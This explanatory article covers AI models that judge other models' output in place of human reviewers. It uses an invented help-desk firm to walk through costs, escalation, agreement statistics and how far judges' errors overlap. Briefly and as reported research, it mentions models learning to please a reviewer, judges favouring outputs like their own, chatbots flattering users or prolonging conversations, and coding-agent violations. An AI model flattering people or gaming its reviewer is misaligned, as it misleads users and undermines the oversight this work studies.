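# Replacing human review with AI models that check one another: costs, escalation and failsafes

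## What a review pipeline of several models does

A review pipeline checks an AI system's output before anyone relies on it. One model writes something, such as a reply to a customer or a change to a program. Other models look for faults in it, and a person reads it only when those models object or seem unsure. Researchers call the checking models "judges" and the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Firms use these pipelines because AI systems now produce text and code faster than people can read it. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, code output per engineer grew by 200% in a year, and according to the company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, reviewers skimmed many proposed changes that needed a close reading.

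An invented firm makes the quantities concrete. It runs the help desk of an online shop, and a model drafts its replies to customers.

| Quantity (all figures invented) | Value |
|---|---|
| AI-drafted replies per month | 100,000 |
| Replies with a serious fault | 2,000 |
| Human check of one reply | 4 minutes, $4, catches 80% of faults |
| Check by three models together | $0.03 per reply |
| Rule for calling a human | any flag from any of the three |
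| Replies that go to a human | 15,000, holding 1,700 of the faults |
| Replies that no human reads | 85,000, holding 300 of the faults |
| Cost of a missed fault | $1,000 |

### One reply, from draft to audit

Suppose a customer of this shop opens a pair of headphones, dislikes them and asks for her money back after 20 days. The drafting model writes a reply offering a full refund. But the shop takes opened goods back for only 14 days, so the draft contains a serious fault.

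The draft goes to the panel, a group of three AI models that judge the same item. Each model receives the customer's message, the draft and the shop's rules, but not the other models' verdicts. This keeps the models from copying one another, though they can still make the same mistake. Two models pass the draft even though it is faulty, and each of these errors is called a miss. The third model flags it. If the draft had been correct, that flag would have been a false alarm. The firm's panel flags 15,000 replies a month, but only 1,700 of them are faulty, so the other 13,300 are false alarms.

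A flag alone is little help to whoever must fix the reply, so the pipeline also needs a critic, a model that names specific faults in an output rather than only scoring it or voting on it. A good critic would point to the 14-day limit, and the drafting model could then write a corrected version. Anthropic's code review tool splits this work among several agents, models that carry out a task in many steps on their own. They search for bugs in parallel, verify the candidates to weed out false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, at least 500 times what the invented panel costs per reply. The cost of AI review therefore depends on whether it is a quick vote on a paragraph or a long investigation of a program.

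The pipeline next estimates how likely the verdict is to be right. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a simple way to do this. Jev is a model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer, with no explanation, and the largest probability serves as its confidence. If Jev puts 0.97 on "sound" and 0.03 on "faulty", its confidence is 0.97. If the confidence is below a set level, called the confidence threshold, the pipeline escalates the item, which means passing it from a cheap reviewer to a stronger model or a human. Reviewers arranged from cheap to expensive, each passing on what it is unsure of, form a cascade. This approach requires decent calibration, meaning that stated confidence matches actual accuracy, so verdicts given at 90% should be right 90% of the time.

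The invented firm has a cruder rule and releases a reply only if all three models pass it. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) examines committees of models that use the same unanimity rule to judge database queries, which can be checked by running them. Because any one judge can reject an output, adding a judge to an existing panel cannot increase the number of misses or reduce the number of false alarms.

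The refund reply has one flag, so it goes to a human, who has four minutes to review it. The critic's note may help her find the fault quickly. But a note can also mislead, because people tend to accept a machine's verdict without checking it, which is known as automation bias.

If the third model had also passed the draft, the promise would have reached the customer without a human reading it. Coverage, the share of items settled without escalation, is 85% at this firm, and 300 faulty replies a month reach customers this way. The firm can estimate how many faults get through from an audit sample, a random selection of passed items that humans check. Only about one in 280 passed replies is faulty, so the auditors must read many sound replies to find a few bad ones.

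### Review for release and review for training

The panel's verdict decides whether a reply may go out, and it can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, which an AI reviewer can score, and the developer then adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent.

The consequences of a mistake differ between the two uses. When the panel misses a fault before release, one customer gets a wrong reply and the firm loses $1,000. A false alarm costs $4 in staff time and delays the reply. In training, no customer is waiting, and one random error among thousands of scores usually has little effect. A consistent error does more harm because the drafting model learns whatever the reviewer rewards and repeats it in later replies. For example, a reviewer that consistently favored generous refund promises would teach the drafting model to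 make them.

Engineers at OpenAI met this difference when they built an automated code reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that their training-time checks aim to catch as many mistakes as possible and may be over-sensitive. Those checks can also draw on extra information about the task. A deployed reviewer often has to work from an incomplete specification, and programmers who get too many false alarms stop using it. For deployment the team therefore accepted that the reviewer would find somewhat fewer bugs, in return for comments that developers trust. They look for findings that maximise

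$$pS - V - (1-p)D$$

where *p* is the probability that the finding is correct, *S* the cost that a correct finding saves, *V* the cost of having a person verify it, and *D* the damage a wrong finding does. Using one reviewer for both purposes can spoil both, they warn: a code-writing model that learns to please the reviewer may become overly cautious or stylised.

The balance between false flags and missed faults that suits programmers may not suit everyone. In the invented firm, about 11% of flags are correct, which would be intolerable in a coding tool. But a missed fault costs the firm $1,000, and a human confirms 80% of the real faults that are flagged, so the average flag prevents about $91 of damage and costs $4 to read.

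### From human labels to AI judges

Developers first used models to judge answers during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which goes back to work by Paul Christiano and others in 2017, crowdworkers read a prompt with two responses and mark the better one. The developer uses tens of thousands of these labels to train a preference model, which predicts the choice people would make and then scores answers during training. As Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constitutional AI*, the immediate reward therefore came from a model, even though the labels came from people.

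Bai and colleagues at Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with about ten principles written in plain language. The model first answered a request designed to draw out harmful content, then criticised its answer in the light of one principle and rewrote it. The cycle could repeat with another principle drawn at random. The researchers trained a model on the final rewrites. In a further stage, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replaced the crowdworkers' choices. Crowdworkers who compared the results judged the models trained on AI feedback less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than those trained on human feedback. Bai and colleagues caution that automating supervision may also obscure how decisions are made.

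From 2023 researchers also used language models to judge finished output. *Vibe Coding on Trial* names MT-Bench, by Zheng and colleagues, for conversation and G-Eval, by Liu and colleagues, for summaries and dialogue as two early examples. Zheng's group found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences about as often as humans agree with one another. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) review this work in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* and add that LLM judges favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge itself wrote them. In 2024 researchers began using juries of smaller models from different vendors, partly to counter such biases.

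Researchers score these judges, like human reviewers, against a reference label, which is the verdict they count as correct. The label is usually one person's verdict or the majority verdict of several people. The models are therefore usually measured against the judgments of the human reviewers they are meant to relieve.

### Too many items, or items too hard

AI safety researchers treat this kind of checking as part of scalable oversight. *Scalable Oversight*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, defines this as the problem of supervising AI outputs reliably even as the systems become smarter than humans. A July 2024 post on the same forum, *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that the more central problem is the number of actions AI systems take, rather than actions no person could understand. On this view, a human could eventually understand any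 one action, but paying people to review them all would cost too much, so oversight techniques are meant to give better judgment for each hour of human work.

At the invented firm, reading all 100,000 replies at four minutes each takes about 6,700 hours a month, which is full-time work for some forty people, and costs $400,000. Any of those forty could recognise a false refund promise. Their 80% catch rate would presumably rise if they had twenty minutes and the customer's order history for each reply, but the review would cost five times as much. The firm has to choose a budget per reply, and that budget determines how subtle a fault its reviewers can find.

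According to the post, review can have too little throughput, meaning that a fixed budget buys too few verdicts, or too much latency, meaning that verdicts arrive too late. Late verdicts leave an AI agent idle until someone approves its next step, or cause a model in training to learn from outdated feedback.

The post grants that there is no practical difference between unaffordable and impossible human judgment when judging one action would cost more than the whole AI project. It expects this to be rare with early powerful systems that are not much smarter than people. In other cases, the difference matters for measuring the panel's errors. If careful human judgment is possible but expensive, the firm can buy it for a few hundred items and use the results as reference labels to learn how often the panel errs. If no human can judge the items, the firm cannot get these labels, and escalating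 to a person accomplishes nothing.

### Three positions on AI review

Some researchers and companies hold that AI can replace most human review if the models do as well as the people who do the work now. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turned that standard into a statistical test, which at least one model passed on nine of ten datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a later and broader trial, tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in only 35.3% of the pairings, or 47.3% when each used its best prompt, and the results depended most on the task. Meta is replacing human reviewers with AI, though for users' posts rather than AI drafts. It announced that AI would take over much of its content review, while people would keep the gravest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts (Meta, 2026). Language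 models had already replaced about half of human moderation requests in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays the Financial Times. In Meta's own tests, they make 13% fewer errors than people.

Others want AI to assist human reviewers and leave the verdict to them. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) objects that a model may agree with people most of the time and still be rating something else. For example, it may reward fluency when the fluent answers happen to be accurate. The paper proposes keeping the human rating as the quantity of interest. People rate a carefully designed subsample, models rate items cheaply, and a formula gives the number of each that a study needs. Toolmakers often take the same position. Anthropic's reviewer comments on code but does not approve it, and Trębacz and colleagues worry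 that teams will read a clean review as a guarantee. Complaints by Meta staff to the Guardian also support caution. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays their claims that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay. The staff are unnamed and their account conflicts with company figures, and neither settles the matter. The drawback of using AI only to assist is that a person who must approve every item is still the bottleneck.

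A more radical objection is that panels give false assurance because the models err together. Three models that share a blind spot, a kind of fault they all miss, may amount to little more than one effective vote. The number of effective votes is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel does. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that language models' mistakes grow more similar as the models grow more capable. Rao and Callison-Burch found that other models' verdicts repeated 96.0% of the errors that Jev made with the greatest confidence, whereas about 50% would have been repeated if the errors were independent. Defenders of panels can answer that the invented firm's three models, however alike, still flag 1,700 of 2,000 faults for three cents a reply. But the objection concerns the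 other 300, which went out with all three models' approval, and a fourth model of the same kind might well approve them too.

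## Measuring human review before replacing it

The invented firm can calculate from timesheets and payroll that a human check takes four minutes and costs $4. Those records don't show that the check catches 80% of serious faults, because a fault the reviewer misses goes unrecorded unless a customer complains. The firm has to run an experiment on its reviewers to measure the catch rate, and without one it has no standard for the AI panel to meet.

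### From a sample to reference labels

The firm draws a random sample, say 1,000 of last month's replies. Three reviewers read each reply independently, under the same written rules and at their usual pace.

How often reviewers agree depends a good deal on the written rules. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean each classified political texts from 14 published studies without discussing them. On one task, about an adversary's domestic politics, their agreement was only about 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they wrote clearer definitions and a rule for mixed cases, it rose to about 0.64. A firm that leaves its rules vague will mistake the disagreement they cause for carelessness in its reviewers.

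Training raises agreement too. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) gave their annotators model examples and then a pilot of 350 tasks, and admitted them to the real work only if they reached 80% accuracy. This is a sensible way to prepare people to produce reference labels, but the firm also wants to know how its ordinary reviewers perform, so it should observe them under ordinary conditions, including when they are tired.

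When the three reviewers disagree, an expert with more time and the customer's order history decides. The expert should also read some replies on which all three agreed, because they may all have missed the same fault. If each reviewer independently misses 20% of faults, all three will miss the same one only 0.8% of the time. But they will all miss any fault that can't be seen without the order history, and the expert won't be asked to decide because the reviewers won't disagree about it.

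The firm uses the expert's verdicts and the checked agreements as reference labels. It compares each reviewer's decisions with these labels to count misses and false alarms, and times the reviews to calculate their cost. If reviewers catch 80% of faults, reading everything would find 1,600 of the 2,000 faults for $400,000, or $250 per fault found.

Rare faults make the experiment expensive. Three readings of 1,000 replies cost $12,000, and the sample contains only about 20 faulty replies. A reviewer who catches 16 of them has a measured catch rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%.

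The firm can narrow that range by adding replies it already knows to be faulty. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had a similar problem in *M-GATE* when they checked AI judges of translation, because most translations scored near the top, so they drew 300 items in equal numbers from four bands of quality. The firm might take its extra faults from complaints, but customers complain only about what they notice, so these faults may be easier to spot than the rest. It should calculate percentages of agreement from the random sample alone, because they change with the proportion of faulty replies. It should also set aside some labelled replies for setting the confidence threshold later.

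### Agreement when faults are rare

The simplest way to compare two reviewers is percent agreement, the share of items on which they give the same verdict. If 2% of replies are faulty, a reviewer who passes every reply unread agrees with the reference labels 98% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

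Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if both reviewers flagged items at their usual rates without looking at them. The firm's panel flags 15% of replies and 2% are faulty, so $P_e$ is 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.85 × 0.98, or 0.836. The observed agreement is 0.864, which gives a kappa of 0.17. On the scale that Han and colleagues take from Landis and Koch, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate, values up to 0.80 are substantial, and higher values are almost perfect.

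The next table compares four reviewers of the same 100,000 replies. All the figures are invented, including a 3% false-alarm rate for the human.

| Reviewer | Misses, of 2,000 faults | False alarms | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 2,000 | 0 | 98.0% | 0 |
| Flags only blatant faults | 1,500 | 200 | 98.3% | 0.36 |
| Human, four minutes each | 400 | 2,940 | 96.7% | 0.47 |
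| Panel, any flag counts | 300 | 13,300 | 86.4% | 0.17 |

The reviewer who flags only blatant faults has the highest agreement but misses three-quarters of the faults. The panel misses the fewest but has the lowest agreement, because its false alarms lower both statistics, even though each false alarm costs the firm $4 and each miss costs $1,000.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) reports the same reversal in a proprietary test set of 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. An AI judge that was 90% accurate missed 36 violations, while one that was 85% accurate missed only 20. The paper recommends balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items passed. A reviewer who passes everything scores only 50% on this measure.

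Balanced accuracy suits their purpose of comparing how often different models misbehave. It suits the invented firm less well, because it gives a percentage point of catch rate the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. For the firm, one point of catch rate is 20 faults a month, worth $20,000, while one point of false alarms is 980 sound replies, which cost $3,920 to read. Balanced accuracy ranks the human (88.5%) above the panel (85.7%), but a firm with these costs should put a dollar value on each rate separately.

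Researchers disagree about whether kappa is reliable when faults are rare. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses it, arguing that it handles unequal classes well. *AdversaBench* (2026) warns that it drops sharply when one label dominates, a paradox that Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), an AI judge of coding agents had a kappa of 0.85 on one kind of violation and slightly below zero on two others. Violations were so rare that a few disagreements were enough to produce the low scores.

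*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) therefore replaces kappa with raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. The last two correct for chance differently from kappa, so they don't give two careful annotators a low score just because faults are rare. But the reviewer who passes everything would score 0.96 out of 1 on PABAK and 0.98 on AC1. A firm needs to report the number of missed faults alongside whichever statistic it uses.

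### How well do two humans agree?

A kappa of 0.7 between an AI judge and a person means little without knowing how well two people agree on the same items. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, made this comparison on a benchmark of chatbot behaviour that encourages emotional dependence, such as flattery or invented personal experiences. Six people labelled 90 responses, with two people labelling each response. The AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with them at a kappa of 0.71, and they agreed with one another at 0.76.

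Huang and colleagues then labelled 180 more responses, 20 for each of nine rules, and the pooled kappas were again fairly close, at 0.65 and 0.73. But agreement was much lower on some individual rules. On the rule against flattery, two people agreed 90% of the time, while three AI judges from different companies agreed with people only 65% to 70% of the time. On tactics that prolong a conversation, one judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with people 57.5% of the time, against 95% between people. The exact gaps are uncertain with only 20 responses per rule, but a firm that looked only at the pooled kappa would have missed them and handed review of flattery to AI too.

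Across some 90,000 verdicts, the same judges ranked the tested chatbots almost identically, but GPT-5.4 found more violations than Claude Opus 4.6 for every chatbot, by up to 12.8 percentage points. Either judge could therefore be used to find out which chatbot behaves best, but a firm that holds back every flagged reply would have a very different workload depending on which judge it chose.

Nakamura and colleagues made a broader comparison, testing 13 models on 100 texts from each of 14 studies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic like kappa that handles more than two reviewers. On the seven tasks where the human coders agreed most, the humans averaged 0.61 with one another, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the humans averaged 0.28 and the same models scored 0.29 to 0.44. The models also agreed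 less with the humans on texts that divided the humans: on the first seven tasks, their raw agreement with a human coder was about 89% when the other two coders agreed and 66% when those two differed.

Nakamura and colleagues infer that many apparent AI errors come from ambiguous texts or rules. This is plausible and helps explain why better definitions brought both people and the more capable models closer together. But the coders had no training and did not reconcile their differences, so a trained team would probably have set a higher standard for the models to match. An agreement of 0.28 is also very low, and a model can match it without anyone knowing whether the model or the people were right.

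In M-GATE, the AI judges agreed with one another more than the human linguists did (alpha of 0.82 versus 0.69). A model translated English sentences into another language and back, and three small models from different companies scored how much of the meaning survived. Three professional linguists scored a sample of 300 items without seeing the models' scores.

Burkert and colleagues also report that the models' average score correlated with the linguists' average at 0.78, higher than the 0.71 between pairs of linguists. This comparison favors the models because averaging three scores removes much of the individual noise. The correlation between one model and one linguist was about 0.65, slightly lower than between two linguists. The models also gave scores 0.21 points lower on the five-point scale. A constant offset doesn't change correlation or rankings, but it would push some sound translations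 below a fixed pass mark.

### Consistency is not correctness

Two reviewers can agree because they both overlook the same fault. High agreement among AI judges may therefore mean that they all apply a rule well, or that they all take the same shortcut. Han and colleagues tested 54 models as judges and found that four agreed with human annotators more than the annotators typically agreed with one another. Han and colleagues call these four models "super-consistent" and say they may be more reliable or may be oversimplifying hard cases.

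In the second part of M-GATE, models had to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences that linguists had written in 30 languages, so the correct answers were known. The two best models answered about 68% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Most were near chance, and models tended to accept faulty sentences rather than reject sound ones. The linguists had kept only sentences that at least two models from a fixed group got wrong, so the scores exaggerate how often models err on ordinary text. But Qwen 3-235B, which was not in that group, scored lowest, well below chance, and made the same kinds of errors as the models in the group.

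The firm must therefore decide whether the AI should match one typical reviewer, the majority of several reviewers, or the truth about whether the reply contains a fault.

A model that exactly reproduced one typical reviewer would miss 400 faults a month, as she does. If three reviewers each catch 80% and err independently, their majority catches about 90% and misses about 208. But if all three miss the same 400 because their screen does not show the order history, their majority is no better than any one of them. If the firm then judged a model against that majority, and the model saw the order history and correctly flagged those 400 replies, the firm would record 400 false alarms.

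Measuring reviewers' accuracy requires correct answers established separately from their reviews. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents datasets of worked solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. For most of the flawed solutions, the datasets record where or why the reasoning fails. A reviewer must decide whether a solution is flawed and, if so, name the flaw. Another model then compares the reviewer's answer with the recorded error.

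Recchia and colleagues tested how well AI models and a single clinician could find errors in solutions to hard medical exam questions. The best of the 2025 models they tested named the error in 80% of the flawed solutions, compared with 34% for the clinician. If they had used the clinician's verdicts as reference labels, they would have counted many of the model's correct findings as mistakes. Several clinicians had established the correct answers, and a group might well have done better than the one who took the test.

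The two tests can also give different results. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound science solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the flaw. The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason. The best model explained the error in 40% of them, and human experts did so in 26%. The experts often disagreed about these arguments, so ambiguity may explain some of the shortfall.

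For the invented firm, a flag for the wrong reason can be as bad as a miss. Suppose a reviewer flags the refund reply from the first section because its tone is curt. If the firm only counts flags, this counts as a catch, but a colleague could then soften the tone and send the reply with the refund promise still in it. The firm should therefore record which fault each reviewer named.

Scores on *FindTheFlaws* do not directly predict performance at a help desk. People or models planted many of the flaws, and the tests used only items that experts considered clear, 222 of the 319 in medicine. Nearly three-quarters of those medical solutions are flawed, compared with 2% of the firm's replies. The datasets test whether a reviewer can recognise a fault, but the firm needs its own sample to learn how many sound replies the same reviewer would flag.

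### Does matching the humans justify replacing them?

The panel may agree with the firm's reviewers as often as the reviewers agree with one another. Nakamura and colleagues conclude from results of this kind that annotation quality alone gives little reason to prefer attentive humans. The argument is strong for routine replies. If the panel and the reviewers differ mainly on replies that people also disagree about, replacing the reviewers with the panel changes little on average, and the panel costs far less.

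The argument does not extend to faults too rare to affect the average. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 faulty replies are dangerous, for instance because they tell a customer to keep using a swelling battery. A random sample of 1,000 replies has an 82% chance of containing none of them. Even if the firm labelled all 100,000 replies, missing all 20 would lower the panel's agreement by only 0.02 percentage points. Passing the alternative annotator test, which also compares a model with human annotators, would not show that the panel catches such faults either.

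The firm can test for these faults directly by collecting or writing 60 dangerous replies, mixing them into ordinary work and giving the same mixture to the panel and the human reviewers. If the panel catches all 60, its true miss rate on dangerous replies is probably below 5%, because a panel with that rate would catch them all only about one time in twenty. The reviewers need the test as much as the panel does, because their 80% is also an average and they may do much better or worse on dangerous replies. If the reviewers miss two and the panel misses ten, equal agreement on routine replies does not justify letting the panel decide dangerous ones alone. The test covers only dangers that someone at the firm thought of, so the firm will also have to keep checking passed replies after launch.

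## How many independent opinions a panel of models holds

A majority vote of independent reviewers can be more reliable than any one of them, and a firm that buys a panel of AI models hopes to get that gain for a few cents per reply. But AI models tend to make the same mistakes, so adding a model helps only if it catches faults the others miss.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem, which concerns voters choosing between two verdicts. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the number of voters grows. For example, if each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time with three voters, 94.2% with five and 98.0% with nine.

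The majority of nine is wrong only if at least five voters err on the same item, which rarely happens when voters are independent. But suppose every voter gets the same 15% of items wrong. The majority then gets those items wrong too, whatever the panel's size, so its accuracy can never exceed 85%. The theorem also implies that a larger panel is wrong more often than a smaller one on items where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

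### Counting effective votes

To measure how far two judges' errors overlap, researchers write a 1 for every item a judge gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right. The correlation between two such lists, φ (phi), is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both judges err on exactly the same items. For two judges with the same error rate *e*, it is

$$\varphi = \frac{b - e^2}{e(1-e)}$$

where *b* is the share of items on which both err. Two judges who each err on 30% of items would both err on 9% of them by chance. If they both err on 17.3%, φ is about 0.40.

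For a panel of *k* judges, with φ now the average over all pairs,

$$\text{effective votes} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

The formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling. Pollsters need it because neighbours tend to give similar answers, so ten interviews on one street are less informative than ten across a country. If one judge's errors have variance σ², the average error of *k* independent judges has variance σ²/*k*. If the judges' errors have correlation φ, that variance is multiplied by 1 + (*k* − 1)φ. Dividing *k* by this factor gives the number of independent judges whose average would vary by the same amount.

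At φ = 0.39, three judges provide about 1.7 effective votes and nine provide about 2.2. Thirty-two would provide 2.4, and no panel, however large, could exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

### Nine judges, then thirty-two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each of the 1,000 items in the main dataset, the models read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common answer served as the reference label. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which gives 2.18 effective votes.

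All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these cases, the models reported a contradiction where most people saw none. All nine agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimous and wrong. This matters to a firm that releases a reply whenever all its models pass it, because the models can all make the same mistake.

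Kohli also simulated nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns as the real ones. The simulated judges' majority vote was right about 94% of the time, but the real judges' majority vote was right only 72.0% of the time. Weighting the judges by their accuracy hardly helped. Across all the datasets, the best stable method of combining votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

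The judges' errors may overlap because some items are hard for everyone. To test this, Kohli grouped the items by how much the human annotators had disagreed about them and shuffled each judge's errors within each group. The mean correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of the overlap. The items could still be hard for models in a way that they are not for people, which would be a shared blind spot.

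The models' errors overlapped even on items with clearer answers. On 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had 2.67 effective votes, and in a separate test with fixed correct answers it had 1.99. These results matter because some of the "errors" on closely split items may not be errors. If 55 people chose one label, 45 chose another and every model sided with the 45, the formula counts a joint mistake although the models' reading was defensible. Different wording and more random sampling changed almost nothing, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

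Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement in September 2026 with 32 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. They used the same three collections of items as Kohli. Judges compare sentences in two of the collections and choose the more plausible of two explanations for an event in the third.

| Task | Nine judges: effective votes | Majority | Best judge | 32 judges: effective votes | Majority | Best judge |
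|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 1.97 | 68.6% | 72.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.23 | 86.5% | 85.3% |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.00 | 93.0% | 93.5% |

Using newer models did not raise the number of effective votes, and neither did adding more models. The majority vote clearly beat the best single judge in only one of the six comparisons.

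Li and colleagues add that a panel's effective size depends on what its users want from it. Some want to know how opinion divides as well as which verdict wins. The split in the 32 models' votes matched the split among the 100 annotators about as closely as a sample of two to four people would. On a measure of how varied the errors are, regardless of their size, the panel was worth four to six and a half people. A panel can therefore make varied errors and still be far from the right answer.

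People's errors overlap less than models' errors do. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item, drawn at random, amount to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. That estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable, but it suggests that adding a human reviewer adds more independence than adding another model.

### When a panel is still worth having

Given these results, a firm might drop the panel and use its best judge. *Replacing Judges with Juries*, a 2024 paper by Pat Verga and colleagues, is part of the case for panels. It reported that several smaller models from different developers outperformed a single large judge across six datasets. Kohli replies that the paper compared the panel with the average individual judge, which a panel can outperform while still doing worse than its best member.

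In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) at Amazon used a panel of models to check 12,726 synthetic product listings in four languages. Each judge read a product's text and decided whether it supported a stated attribute, such as a silver finish, contradicted it or left it open. Seven models with three prompts each made 21 judges. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.36, so their votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Even so, the majority vote matched the reference labels 95.0% of the time, more often than any single judge. The whole job cost $290.50, or 2.3 cents per product.

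The reference labels favoured the panel, however. A program had given each listing an initial label, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without human review whenever the panel's majority agreed with it, as happened for 88.9% of the listings. On these, the panel was automatically scored as right and any dissenting judge as wrong. When an expert audited 400 of them, 3.0% of the labels proved wrong. Allowing for such errors lowers the panel's accuracy to about 93%, roughly what the best model family scored on the uncorrected labels. The panel's lead over its best member may therefore be small or nonexistent.

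In the audit, the expert found no errors in 100 listings on which all 21 judges agreed, so the true error rate for such listings is probably below 3%. Unanimous verdicts were more reliable here than in Kohli's test, perhaps because it is usually clearer whether a product description mentions a silver finish than whether one sentence implies another.

A panel also protects a firm that does not know which judge is best. In the 32-judge study, Grok 4.6 was the least accurate model on one set of sentence pairs and the most accurate at choosing explanations. A firm needs reference labels for its own work to identify its best judge, and may have to repeat the comparison when the work changes.

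How the firm combines the verdicts also matters. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

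Manrique and colleagues conclude that no automatic rule can recover those minority answers, because nothing marks the dissenting model as the correct one. A review pipeline can instead send any disagreement to a human. Under a majority rule, the third model's flag on the refund reply would have been outvoted two to one, and the faulty promise would have gone out. The invented firm's any-flag rule keeps that correct verdict but produces more false alarms.

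### Why models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

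Kim and colleagues then looked for what such pairs had in common. Other things being equal, two models from the same company in the larger collection agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often, and two with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. In the smaller collection, a shared company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

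More capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, which makes it hard to build a panel that is both accurate and diverse. To test this trend, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, so that models derived from one another would not distort the result. They also corrected for how often two accurate models agree because both are right. The trend remained, and harder questions accounted for little of it. But their data are multiple-choice answers, and they do not claim to have shown what causes the trend.

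Buying models from different companies gives less protection than it seems to. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The most similar pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, leaving seven judges, the effective votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Seven judges with the original average correlation would have had 2.09 effective votes, so picking the best models made the overlap worse. Using models from different companies still helps more than giving one model different instructions. In the Amazon test, three models from different developers with one prompt each reached 91.8%, while one model with three prompts reached 89.9%.

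*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made in forecasting 568 events. At that correlation, three models would count as only 1.2 independent votes. That figure should not be applied to review work, because Spiro measured error by subtracting each outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast probability. By that method, two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro suggests that the models' errors may be correlated because of overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and the design that most language models share, but did not test these causes separately.

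The comparison should also include the model that drafts the replies, since judges tend to favour output from models like themselves. A judge that would have made the same refund promise is unlikely to flag it.

### The 300 faults that all three models miss

Suppose that each of the invented firm's three models, working alone, misses 30% of the faults. If their errors were independent, all three would miss the same fault 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), and 54 of the 2,000 faulty replies would go out each month, compared with the 300 that the firm's panel misses.

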